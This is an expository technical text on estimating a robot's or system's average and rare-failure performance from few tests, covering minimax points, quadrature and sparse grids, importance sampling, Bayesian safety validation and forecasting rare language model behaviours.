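No estimate from these scores can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose every score is 0.5. One function that fits the scores equals 0.5 plus $L$ times the distance from $x$ to the nearest test point. Another subtracts that amount from 0.5 instead. Their averages are $0.5+L/(4n)$ and $0.5-L/(4n)$. Since the scores are identical, the tester must report the same estimate for both functions, and will be wrong by at least $L/(4n)$ for one of them. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call such a function a fooling function.

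Moving the points doesn't help either. For any $n$ points, the fooling function's average departure from 0.5 is $L$ times the average distance from a condition to its nearest test point. The conditions within distance $t$ of some test point cover a length of at most $2nt$, so at least $1-2nt$ of the range lies farther away. The average distance is therefore at least

$$\int_0^{1/(2n)}(1-2nt)\,dt=\frac{1}{4n},$$

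with equality only for the midpoints. This makes them the minimax points for the class. Krieg and Ullrich prove the result on a circle, where the range has no ends, and note that it is essentially the same on an interval. They trace it back at least to Sukharev's work of the late 1970s, which includes *Optimal numerical integration formulas for some classes of functions of several variables* (Sukharev, 1979).

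If all table heights from 60 to 90 cm are equally likely and the success rate changes by at most 0.02 per centimetre, $L$ is 0.6 when the heights are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Testing at fifteen heights, 61, 63 and so on up to 89 cm, then guarantees an error of at most 0.01, apart from noise. If the success rate could change by up to 0.2 per centimetre, the same fifteen heights would only guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

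The guarantee is usually pessimistic. The curve $1-x^2$ has a steepest slope of 2, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 50 midpoints. Three midpoints give 0.676, which is within 0.01 of the true average of 2/3, but the guaranteed error bound for three points is 0.167. The bound is this loose because it must also hold for success rates that zigzag between the test points, which few testers would expect from a robot.

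The scores can tighten the bound, given $L$. Suppose the robot is tested at 75 and 80 cm, and its success rate can again change by at most 0.02 per centimetre. If the success rates are 0.9 and 0.8, the curve between them must be a straight line, because it has to fall as steeply as the limit allows the whole way. If both are 0.9, the rate at 77.5 cm could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95. Identical scores at every test point tighten the bound least. Krieg and Ullrich use the curve halfway between the highest and lowest curves that fit the scores, which gives the smallest worst-case error for those scores.

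For classes like this one, Bakhvalov showed that choosing each height in light of earlier scores gives a deterministic rule no better worst-case guarantee than fixing all the heights in advance, as *Adaptive approximation of monotone functions* (2023) recounts. This is because a tester who sees a score of 0.5 on every test still ends up with some set of $n$ heights, and there is a pair of fooling functions for that set too.

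With $L=1$ and a single test, the midpoint has a largest error of 1/4. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Estimating the Average of a Lipschitz-Continuous Function from One Sample*, show that drawing the point at random from a suitable distribution can reduce the largest expected error to $1-\sqrt3/2$, or about 0.134, because the worst function for one point is not the worst for another. A uniform distribution does not reduce it, since a uniformly random point misses the average of $f(x)=x$ by 1/4 in expectation. Even with a suitable distribution, a single draw can be off by more than 1/4, because 0.134 bounds only the expected error.

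Test points should be closer together around the more common table heights. Das and Kempe cite an earlier result that the best $k$ fixed points are the $k$-median of the conditions, the set that minimizes the average distance from a condition to its nearest test point. The score at each test point is then weighted by the total probability of the conditions nearest to that point.

### The worst function is not the worst condition

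The maximum in "minimax" is over all the functions that the tester considers possible, and the tester chooses the points to minimize the error for the worst of them. The points therefore don't depend on where the robot actually fails. For three tests they are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, whether the robot does worst in the dark or in glaring light.

The robot with success rate $1-x^2$ does worst in complete darkness, at $x=1$. A single test there gives a score of 0, which is 0.67 below the average. This test shows how badly the robot can do, but estimating the average requires test points that represent the conditions around them.

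The tester may instead know only that the success rate never rises as the light gets dimmer. Between two neighbouring test points, the curve must then stay between their scores. The trapezoidal rule joins the scores with straight lines, so its estimate for each interval is the middle of the possible range, and the error there is at most half the interval's width times the drop in the score. Since the drops add up to at most 1, $n$ equally spaced points that include both ends give a total error of at most $1/(2(n-1))$, and 51 points guarantee 0.01. This bound holds even if the curve jumps, as long as it never rises. According to *Adaptive approximation of monotone functions*, Kiefer proved that the trapezoidal rule is optimal for monotone functions among all deterministic methods, including those that choose points adaptively. Methods that combine adaptive choice with randomness do better.

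### Grids for several factors

With table height, light and camera angle each on a scale from 0 to 1, a product grid extends the one-dimensional rules to three factors by testing every combination of the chosen values. Gauss's rule then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points and Simpson's has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Each point's weight is the product of its three one-dimensional weights. Both grids are exact for every polynomial in which no factor has a power above 3.

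Suppose that the three factors multiply, so that $f(x,y,z)=(1-x^2)(1-y^2)(1-z^2)$. The average is $(2/3)^3$, or 0.296, and Gauss's eight points recover it exactly.

For Lipschitz functions, Krieg and Ullrich analyse a product grid with $m$ midpoints per factor. If the success rate changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any factor, the error in the estimated average is at most $L/(2m)$. With three factors, ten values per factor make 1,000 conditions and guarantee an error of at most $L/20$. They also prove that no choice of 1,000 points can guarantee an error below $L/80$ in this case. For a fixed error bound, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of factors.

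Sparse grids, which Smolyak introduced in 1963, leave out most of the combinations. *On Weak Tractability of the Clenshaw–Curtis Smolyak Algorithm* (Hinrichs, Novak and Ullrich, 2013) describes a version based on a sequence of one-dimensional rules. The lowest level uses only the midpoint, the next is Simpson's rule, and the one after that has five points. Each new level adds a correction to the estimate. From the midpoint to Simpson's rule, the correction has weights of 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6. A product grid combines every correction in one factor with every correction in the others. Smolyak's method keeps only the combinations whose levels add up to at most a limit $k$.

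With $k=1$ and three factors, this means starting from the centre of the range and correcting for one factor at a time. The centre's weight starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 for each factor, which leaves 0. The other six points each have a weight of 1/6. So the tester runs the robot with the lowest and the highest table at medium light and camera angle, does the same for the extremes of light and of camera angle, and averages the six success rates. The result is exact for polynomials of total degree (the sum of the powers in a term) up to 3. For the multiplied success rate above, which has degree 6, it gives 0.281 instead of 0.296. With $k=2$, the rule uses 25 points, against 125 on the corresponding product grid, and the error shrinks to 0.0006.

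None of the six tests combines two extremes, so a robot that fails only when the table is high and the light is dim would pass all of them. A sparse grid is accurate when such interactions are mild. Mixed derivatives measure these interactions, for example how much the effect of light on the success rate changes as the table gets higher. Krieg and Ullrich report that if all mixed derivatives up to order $s$ in each factor are bounded, the error of Smolyak's method falls faster than $n^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ below $s$, whatever the number of factors, although the constant factor may be huge. Hinrichs and colleagues explain that if only the derivatives up to total order $r$ are bounded, the rate drops to about $n^{-r/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, and no other method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

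Smolyak's weights can be negative. With four factors and $k=1$, the centre has weight −1/3 and each of the eight outer points has weight 1/6. A robot that always succeeds at the centre and always fails at the outer points would get an estimated success rate of −1/3. Negative weights also amplify noise. The absolute weights add to 5/3, so if every measured success rate is off by 0.05, the estimate can be off by 0.083. With positive weights that add to 1, the error would be at most 0.05.

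All these grids assume that the factors vary independently and uniformly. Using percentiles in place of raw values handles uneven distributions but not dependence, such as that between table height, light and camera angle in the five-condition example. The tester can instead apply a uniform grid to the product $f(x)\,p(x)$, but this requires a formula for the density $p(x)$, and the product has to be smooth.

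### Evenly spread points with equal weights

Low-discrepancy points, such as the Halton and Sobol sequences, cover the range more evenly than random ones without forming a full grid. The tester can choose any number of points and takes the plain mean of the scores. The star discrepancy $D^*_n$ measures how unevenly the points are spread. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between a box's volume and the share of the points inside it. If a box with a volume of 1/8 contains 15 of 100 points, the discrepancy is at least 0.025.

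The Koksma–Hlawka inequality bounds the error by

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)-\int f(x)\,dx\right|\le V(f)\,D^*_n ,$$

where $V(f)$ is the Hardy–Krause variation. In one dimension, this is the total amount by which $f$ rises and falls over the range. The curve $1-x^2$ falls from 1 to 0, so its variation is 1, and $n$ midpoints have a discrepancy of $1/(2n)$. The bound is therefore $1/(2n)$, which happens to equal the minimax bound for this curve.

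With several factors, the variation also includes their interactions. For a smooth function of two factors, it is the integral of the absolute mixed derivative over the square, plus the variation along the two edges where one factor is at its maximum. The multiplied success rate has a variation of 1 for any number of factors, because it is 0 wherever a factor is at its maximum and its absolute mixed derivative integrates to 1. The error is therefore at most the discrepancy of the points.

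For good sequences, the discrepancy falls roughly as $(\log n)^d/n$, which is eventually faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of random sampling. With three factors and a few hundred tests, the logarithmic term can still be large enough to make the bound useless, even if the actual error is small. The bound also requires the variation to be finite. A success rate that drops from 1 to 0 along a slanted line in the plane of light and table height has infinite variation, so the inequality gives no bound on the error.

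### Test points for uncertain controllers

Control engineers have used small sets of weighted points to estimate a closely related average. A controller for a heater or a pump depends on a model of the machine, and the model's parameters are uncertain. The engineer wants to tune the controller to keep its expected cost low over the probable parameter values. The parameters correspond to the condition $x$, their probability distribution to $p(x)$, and the cost to the score.

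Mercader, Soltesz and Baños (2016), in *PID Synthesis under Probabilistic Parametric Uncertainty*, assume a Gaussian distribution and choose the points by matching its moments. After rescaling the $n$ parameters to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, they require

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\big(x^{(i)}_1\big)^{N_1}\cdots\big(x^{(i)}_n\big)^{N_n}=\mathbb E\big[x_1^{N_1}\cdots x_n^{N_n}\big]$$

for all powers that add up to at most a chosen order. These are the equations of polynomial exactness again, with a Gaussian in place of the uniform distribution.

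The unscented transform, well known from tracking and navigation, solves them up to order 3. With three parameters and the usual setting, it has six equally weighted points, two along each axis at √3 standard deviations from the mean. As on the small sparse grid, no point has more than one parameter away from its mean, so the sum for $x_1^2x_2^2$ is 0, but the true mean is 1. An extension called CUT4 adds the corners of a cube. For three parameters, it has six points on the axes with weight 0.16 each and eight corners with weight 0.005 each. It matches all moments up to order 5, and all its weights are positive.

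Mercader and colleagues tried both methods on a machine whose gain, rate of decay and delay each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05, so CUT4's corner points set each parameter to either 0.5 or 1.5. They were designing a PI controller, which reacts to the current error and the accumulated error, to correct disturbances quickly while staying robust. They measured robustness by the peak sensitivity, which is higher when the system is closer to instability, and required its mean plus one standard deviation to be at most 1.6. They used the test points to average only this measure, because the tuning objective depended only on the controller.

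Random sampling with 10,000 parameter sets took 15 minutes and gave a ragged boundary between acceptable and unacceptable controllers. Doubling the sample hardly improved the boundary. CUT4 used 14 points and ran 720 times faster than random sampling, and the unscented transform was about twice as fast as CUT4. Mercader and colleagues recommend CUT4 over the unscented transform because it is fast enough and can be more accurate.

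They then tested the resulting controller on random parameter sets. Its peak sensitivity was at most 1.6 for 93% of them, compared with 51% for a controller tuned only to the mean parameters. They state both figures to within 2 percentage points with 98% confidence. This requires 5,757 samples by the formula they use, which is the same as Hoeffding's bound. Returning to random sampling makes sense here because matching moments doesn't guarantee accuracy for a function that jumps between 0 and 1.

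A second example averages the tuning objective itself. The machine oscillates, so positive and negative errors would partly cancel if added up. Mercader and colleagues therefore minimised the expected absolute error, using CUT4 to compute the average. The resulting integral gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to accumulated error, was 3.46, compared with 5.70 from tuning that let the errors cancel.

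The speed comes partly from calculating the cost with a known equation. A second evaluation at the same parameters gives the same answer, whereas the grasping robot would need repeated runs at each of the 14 points. The engineers can also inspect the equation to judge how the cost responds to each parameter, which nobody can do so directly with a neural network.

### What the tester has to know in advance

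Most of the error bounds are a product of two numbers, one that depends on the test points and one that depends on the unknown function. The table lists these bounds for the noise-free case, with deployment factors that vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Largest error | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ midpoints | $L/(4n)$ | the steepest possible slope, $L$ |
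| Trapezoidal rule, $n$ points | $1/(2(n-1))$ | that the success rate only rises or only falls |
| Simpson, 3 points | $M/2880$ | the largest possible fourth derivative, $M$ |
| Gauss, 2 points | $M/4320$ | the same $M$ |
| Product grid, $m$ midpoints per factor | $L/(2m)$ | the steepest slope, with all factors on a common scale |
| Low-discrepancy points | $V(f)\,D^*_n$ | the variation, $V(f)$ |

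Sparse grids are harder to put in such a table. Hinrichs and colleagues point out that the classical error bound contains unknown constants, so it is meaningful only for a fixed dimension and a very large number of points. The moment-matching rules have no error bound unless the engineer can bound the higher derivatives of the cost.

It is hard to judge how large the fourth derivative of a robot's success rate could be. A limit on the slope is easier to judge, but it too has to come from something other than the scores, because they can understate the slope. For example, three midpoint tests of the curve $1-x^2$ give success rates of 0.972, 0.75 and 0.306. The steepest slope between neighbouring points is 1.33, while the true maximum is 2, at the dark end, which no test reached. Noise makes the estimate even less reliable, because a chance difference between two success rates can suggest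 a steep slope where there is none.

Software for numerical integration often estimates its error from the function values. It computes the integral with some points, repeats with more, and stops when the two answers agree. Clancy, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms*, built a function with narrow spikes to defeat one such routine, MATLAB's quad. The integral was about 0.369, but quad evaluated the function only between the spikes and returned 0, despite a requested accuracy of $10^{-14}$. A second function was not zero at the test points, but two successive estimates agreed by coincidence, and quad returned 0.173 instead of 0.193. The usual error estimate for the trapezoidal rule, a third of the difference between successive answers, is reliable only if one already has a limit on how much the third derivative varies.

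These functions were built to deceive, but Clancy and colleagues also quote James Lyness, who warned in 1983 that such routines were likely to fail on perhaps 1 to 5% of apparently reasonable problems, with no straightforward way to tell which ones.

Their own remedy limits the function's shape instead of placing a fixed limit on the function. The user sets a maximum, $\tau$, for the ratio of the total change in slope to the average departure of the slope from its mean. With $\tau$ set, the algorithm can calculate a valid error bound from the function values and determine when to stop. For $1-x^2$, the ratio is 4, and a user who set $\tau$ to 10 and asked for an error of 0.01 would need at most 36 values. Multiplying the function by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the user need not know how large the slopes are, but $1/\tau$ still expresses how narrow a spike the algorithm is designed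 to handle.

The algorithm raises $\tau$ when the function values show that it is too small, but they cannot show that it is large enough. Clancy and colleagues used randomly generated functions with bumps to test a version that recovers the whole curve. With a starting ratio of 10, it failed without warning on 74% of the functions. With a starting ratio of 1,000, it failed without warning on 12% and with a warning on another 8%.

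Krieg and Ullrich accept that the right class of functions is often unclear in applications, but they defend worst-case analysis as a way to learn which assumptions reduce the number of measurements needed. Bayesian quadrature replaces the class with a probability distribution over functions, which is also an assumption.

A tester can recover some of the information by randomizing the placement. The tester starts with 64 low-discrepancy points, draws one random shift for each factor, and applies these shifts to every point, wrapping any point that leaves the range around to the opposite side. Each shifted point is then uniformly distributed, so the mean score is an unbiased estimate of the average. Eight independent shifts take 512 tests and give eight estimates, whose spread indicates the error without requiring a value for $V(f)$, but does not guarantee a bound on it. Hoeffding's inequality,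 applied to eight independent averages between 0 and 1, guarantees only an error of at most 0.48 with 95% confidence, so a useful error bar from so few shifts depends on the shifts being typical. Drawing the shifts after the developer has submitted the robot also keeps the test points secret.

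## Testing the worst conditions, and failures that are rare

Safety engineers often look for the condition under which a system does worst, and they may know its score there before anyone has estimated the average. That score bounds the average if the search found the worst condition. Finding that condition takes many runs, whereas a tester can compute minimax points without running the robot.

### Bounds from the worst score

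Let the robot's lowest score be $m$, at condition $x^*$, and let $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$. No score is below $m$, and no score exceeds $m$ by more than $L$ times the distance from $x^*$:

$$m\le f(x)\le m+L\,|x-x^*| .$$

Multiplying by $p(x)$ and integrating over all conditions gives

$$m\le\mu\le m+L\int |x-x^*|\,p(x)\,dx .$$

The integral on the right is the mean distance from $x^*$.

Suppose that only the light varies, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, and that $L=1$. The robot does worst at $x^*=0.5$, where it succeeds in 40% of grasps. Distances from 0.5 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so their mean is 0.25, and the average performance lies between 0.4 and $0.4+0.25=0.65$. The average is 0.4 if the robot succeeds 40% of the time in every light, and 0.65 if its success rate rises as steeply as $L$ allows on both sides of 0.5.

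A tester who got the same score at 0.5, without knowing whether that was the worst condition, could conclude only that the average is between 0.16 and 0.65. The average would be 0.16 if the success rate fell with a slope of 1 on both sides of 0.5 until it reached 0. Knowing that the tested condition is the worst raises only the lower bound.

The upper bound also depends on where the worst condition is. If the robot's lowest success rate, 0.4, occurs in complete darkness, at $x^*=1$, the mean distance doubles to 0.5 and the upper bound rises to 0.9, or 0.82 if we cap success rates at 1. For the robot with success rate $1-x^2$, the worst score is 0, also in complete darkness, and $L$ is 2. With the same cap, the bounds are 0 and 0.75, which are little help in estimating an average of 0.67.

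### When the search misses the worst condition

The lower bound fails if some untested condition scores below $m$. Many searches move in small steps towards worse scores and stop when every small step leads to a better one, at a condition that may be the worst only in its neighbourhood.

Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H∞ synthesis*, ran such a search on a model of a spacecraft with two large flexible solar panels. The model has 43 uncertain mechanical properties, and they looked for the combination that made the controlled spacecraft least stable. Searches from 100 random starting points ended in several different places. If a share $r$ of the starting points leads to the true worst condition, then $N$ random starts find it at least once with probability $1-(1-r)^N$. If $r$ is 5%, a tester needs 59 starts to be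 95% sure of finding the worst condition, but nobody knows $r$ beforehand, and it may be tiny.

The team got better results by first evaluating 460 random combinations and then starting the search from the worst of them. They repeated this procedure 100 times, and it did consistently better than either random sampling or local search alone, but it is still not guaranteed to find the worst combination.

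Random tests do support a weaker claim. The chance that $N$ of them all miss a set of conditions with probability $\varepsilon$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so a tester can be $1-\gamma$ confident that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of conditions scores below the worst one observed if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\gamma}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For $\varepsilon=\gamma=0.01$, this gives 459 tests, which Kassarian and colleagues rounded up. If the worst of 459 random draws from $p(x)$ has a success rate of 0.4, then with 99% confidence the average performance is at least 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, even if the robot always fails in the remaining 1% of conditions. This lower bound needs no Lipschitz constant, but it is a poor use of the tests, because by Hoeffding's inequality the plain mean of the same 459 scores is within 0.076 of the average, also with 99% confidence.

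Noise causes a different error. Suppose the robot's true success rate is 0.8 under all of 20 conditions, and the tester runs ten grasps in each. There is a 92% chance that at least one condition shows six or fewer successes. If the tester used that result as $m$, the upper bound would be too low, because the true success rate under that condition is still 0.8. The tester can remove this selection effect by running new grasps under the selected condition and estimating $m$ from those alone.

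A search also produces many failures on the way, so a plain average of its results underestimates the system's average performance. In the example with five conditions, suppose the search divides its runs equally between the two worst, D and E. The robot succeeds 60% of the time under D and 10% under E, so the mean is 35%, while its average performance is 83%. Each score is right, but D and E together make up only 15% of the robot's work. Running the search for longer doesn't help, because a better search spends even more of its runs on failures. To estimate the average from these results, the tester has to weight them by how often the conditions occur.

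### Worst case, average and scenarios in control design

Control engineers have argued for decades about whether to design for the worst case or the average. *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* (Garatti and Campi, 2013) gives the reasons for each approach and for a compromise between them. Let $\theta$ be a controller's settings and $\ell(\theta,x)$ its cost under condition $x$.

The worst-case approach picks the settings that minimise

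$$\max_x \ell(\theta,x).$$

The worst-case approach needs only a set of possible conditions, not their probabilities. Engineers adopted it out of concern for stability, because an established design method could produce controllers that were very sensitive to small errors in the assumed parameters. They would not accept a small chance of instability in exchange for better performance. Garatti and Campi consider the approach suitable when the uncertainty is moderate enough that one controller can perform adequately under every condition. When the uncertainty is large, as it almost always is with outside disturbances such as gusts of wind, guarding against the worst case spoils performance under the other conditions.

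The average approach minimises $\int \ell(\theta,x)\,p(x)\,dx$. It is less conservative than the worst-case approach, and engineers often use it for random disturbances. Garatti and Campi object that it gives the designer no way to adjust the level of protection. One remedy is to average an exponential of $\ell$, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

Their own proposal is to minimise the highest cost over a set of conditions with probability $1-\varepsilon$, leaving out the conditions whose removal lowers that cost most. The designer can vary $\varepsilon$ to see how much accepting more risk reduces the highest remaining cost. In the example with five conditions, leaving out E, which has probability 0.05, raises the worst success rate from 0.10 to 0.60.

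Choosing which conditions to leave out is harder when many parameters vary. If an engineer shrinks the range of each of ten independent, uniformly distributed parameters to 70% of its width, the smaller box of conditions contains only $0.7^{10}$, or less than 3%, of the original probability. The design is then no longer protected against about 97% of cases. Yet the region responsible for the high cost may be very small. A region covering half the range of every parameter, from a corner of the original box to its centre, has a probability of only $1/2^{10}$, or less than 0.1%.

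Garatti and Campi look for such regions using scenarios, which are random draws from $p(x)$. Their algorithm optimises the controller against the worst scenario in the sample, then removes scenarios one at a time to lower the cost. For each design, it reports a cost limit and a bound on the probability of exceeding it. The cost can depend on the conditions in any way, but it must be convex in the controller settings, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

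### Conditional value at risk

A limit that holds for all but 5% of conditions says nothing about how bad those 5% are. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share of cases. With the share set to $1-\beta$, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int \max\big(\ell(x)-\alpha,\,0\big)\,p(x)\,dx\right\},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss under condition $x$. The smallest $\alpha$ that attains the minimum is the value at risk, the loss that separates the worst share from the rest. If $\beta$ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

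For the robot with five conditions, let the loss be the failure rate and let $\beta=0.85$. The worst 15% of cases are conditions D and E, with failure rates of 0.40 and 0.90. Their average failure rate, weighted by probability, is (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.90)/0.15 = 0.57, so the robot succeeds in 43% of grasps in these cases.

In *Robust H2/H∞ control under stochastic requirements* (Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues, 2025), the spacecraft team replaced the worst case with this measure, using $\beta=0.95$. They tuned 72 controller settings to minimise the effect of sensor noise on the actuators, subject to limits on the stability margin and on how well the spacecraft follows commands. They scaled both limits to 1, so a value above 1 breaks the requirement. The table gives results for the noise objective and the stability margin.

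| Measure | Worst-case design | Conditional value at risk design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, mean | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Sensor noise, worst case | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Stability margin, mean | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Stability margin, worst 5% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Stability margin, worst case | 0.93 | 2.05 |

Sensitivity to noise fell by about 30%. In exchange, the worst combination of mechanical properties now violates the stability-margin requirement by a factor of two. The highest value in 10,000 random combinations was 1.58, and only a targeted search found the combination that reached 2.05. By the formula for the worst of $N$ tests, the team could still be 99.99% confident that at least 99.9% of combinations lie below 1.58.

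The team relaxed the limit on the margin but still required the spacecraft to be stable, and they checked this afterwards with a worst-case search. Their method assumes that the probabilities of the mechanical properties are known exactly, and their optimiser was not formally guaranteed to find the best design. The result also comes from a single simulated system.

A tester needs many more real runs to estimate conditional value at risk than to estimate the average, because the estimate uses only the worst results. With $\beta=0.95$, it uses only the worst five of a hundred random tests.

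### Rare failures that dominate the average

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a condition with probability 0.001 can change the average by at most 0.001. A rare condition can matter much more when some failures cost far more than others. Dropping a block costs the robot's owner almost nothing, but striking a person's hand could cost more than all the blocks dropped in a year.

Suppose a condition with probability 0.001 causes a loss of 1,000, and all other conditions cause none. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. A hundred random tests all miss the condition with probability $0.999^{100}$, about 90%, and the tester then reports an expected loss of 0. If one test hits it, the estimate is 10, ten times too high. Random sampling makes the estimates correct on average over many testers, but no individual tester gets an estimate near 1.

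The typical error with 100 tests is 3.2, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100,000 tests. Even after 100 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3%, which means an expected loss of up to 30.

### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the error by deliberately testing the dangerous conditions more often and then correcting for having done so. This is called importance sampling. The tester chooses a second distribution $q(x)$, the proposal, which gives the dangerous conditions more probability than $p(x)$ does, and draws $n$ test points from it. Each observed loss $\ell(x_i)$ then receives the weight $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, and the estimate is the mean of the weighted losses:

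$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\ell(x_i).$$

A condition that the tester draws 500 times too often gets a weight of 1/500. The expected value of each term is

$$\int \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\int \ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx ,$$

because $q(x)$ cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that gives positive probability to every condition where both the loss and $p(x)$ are above 0.

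Suppose the tester draws the rare condition half the time. Its weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so each test of that condition contributes 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 and every other test contributes 0. Over many tests, these contributions average 1, which is the correct value. The table compares this proposal with some others, for 100 tests each.

| Probability of the rare condition in each test | Weight | Contribution of one hit | Chance that all 100 tests miss | Typical error |
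|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, as in deployment | 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2 | practically 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10,000 | 99% | 10 |

Drawing only the rare condition gives the exact answer here because that condition accounts for the whole loss. In general, the error vanishes if $q(x)$ is proportional to $\ell(x)\,p(x)$, but a tester who could construct that proposal would already know the answer. The proposal in the last row does harm even though it satisfies the condition for unbiasedness, because 99 testers in 100 would see no loss. If the proposal gave the rare condition a probability of 0, the estimate would be 0 however many tests the tester ran.

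The tester can build the proposal by searching for failures and fitting a distribution $s(x)$ around those found. Since the search may have missed some failures, it is safer to draw half of the final test points from $s(x)$ and half from $p(x)$. Then $q(x)=\tfrac12 s(x)+\tfrac12 p(x)$ is at least half of $p(x)$ everywhere, so no weight exceeds 2. This loses some accuracy near the known failures, but the estimate is never much less accurate than one from random sampling.

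Unlike random sampling, importance sampling requires a formula for $p(x)$ to calculate the weights. An error in the assumed probability of a rare condition also biases the estimate. If the true probability in the example is 0.002, the expected loss is 2, but estimates that use 0.001 will centre on 1.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

The search can itself use predictions about untested conditions. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a surrogate to the results after each round of tests. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted failure probability and an uncertainty at every condition. Each round adds three tests:

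- One explores, at the condition where the uncertainty multiplied by a power of $p(x)$ is greatest.
- One refines the boundary between success and failure, where the predicted failure probability is close to one half.
- One is a random draw from the predicted failure region, with common conditions more likely than rare ones.

In the exploring and refining tests, the influence of $p(x)$ fades over the rounds, so the method starts with the conditions that matter most in use and spreads to the others later.

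The main trial tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The aviation company Xwing was developing the network for autonomous landing. The images came from a flight simulator, and the team varied only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. They assumed that angles cluster around 3 degrees and that short distances are the most common. They counted a failure when the network did not detect the runway.

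Of the 999 tests in the search, 571 (57.2%) ended in failure. The detector's estimated failure probability in use was 0.58%, so averaging the search results would have given a figure about a hundred times higher. Random sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 tests, enough to estimate the probability with a typical error of about 40%. The team's estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but they had no independent figure to compare it with.

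They did have exact answers for three artificial two-dimensional problems. After 999 tests, the method's error was below 1% on all three. With the same surrogate, spreading the test points over the whole range (on a grid, in a Sobol sequence or at random) gave errors of 17% to 58% on two of the problems and 0.3% to 10% on the third.

For a system without noise, the final estimate comes from the surrogate rather than from weighting the real test results. The team evaluated the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 conditions and added up the probability of those where it predicted failure. If the surrogate predicts success in a failure region that no one has tested, the estimate leaves that region out and is too low. The exploring tests reduce this risk. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 tests, the error was 3.6% with all three kinds of test, compared with 94%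 with boundary refinement alone, which tends to concentrate on one region.

For systems with noise, Moss and colleagues instead apply importance weights to the real results. They also point out that someone still has to check whether the simulator matches reality. At the time, Xwing was using the method to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The grid of 250,000 conditions is practical only because there are two factors.

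### Learning a proposal for long sequences of disturbances

Failures often result from a sequence of small disturbances, such as one gust after another. A single run may then contain hundreds of random numbers, far too many for a grid. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to choose a distribution for the next disturbance based on the system's current state. For instance, if a pendulum is already leaning left, the network learns to favor disturbances that push it further left. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of the disturbance's ordinary probability density divided by its density under the network's distribution.

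They tested the method in 2024 on four simulated systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. One was the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16, where each run used 1,200 random numbers, for six disturbances at each of 200 steps. They used 50,000 runs per estimate and repeated each estimate ten times. For the pendulum, another of the four systems, 50,000 random runs contain about one failure. Compared with the failure probabilities measured from ten million random runs, the new method's estimates were off by 6% to 18% on average, and those from random sampling by 28% to 81%.

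An older method, a version of the cross-entropy method, repeatedly refits a simpler proposal distribution that ignores the current state. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but this proposal sampled falls in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, so a tester who repeated the procedure to check it would have found that the estimates agreed closely, even though they all missed about half of the failures.

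Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) had earlier applied a similar idea to a learned policy in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*. The policy had learned to cross a small grid with a moving patch of lava, and it failed about four times in 1,000. Their adaptive method needed 552 attempts on average for its estimate to settle, compared with 19,306 for random sampling, and both gave nearly the same failure probability. The method needed a simulator in which the testers could control the lava, and a physical workplace seldom offers that kind of control.

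### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

A language model tested on a few thousand queries may answer billions once deployed. The queries are the conditions here, and nobody has a formula for their distribution $p(x)$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small random sample.

They begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the performance function again, with the behaviour counted as 1 and its absence as 0. Asking a query once usually doesn't produce the behaviour, but asking it many times may reveal a chance of 1 in 500. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, the model's output probabilities give the elicitation probability directly.

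Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It indicates roughly how risky the worst of $n$ queries will be. A result from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)\approx c+k\log n$$

once $n$ is large enough. Jones and colleagues fit the constants $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and extend the straight line to the number of queries expected in use.

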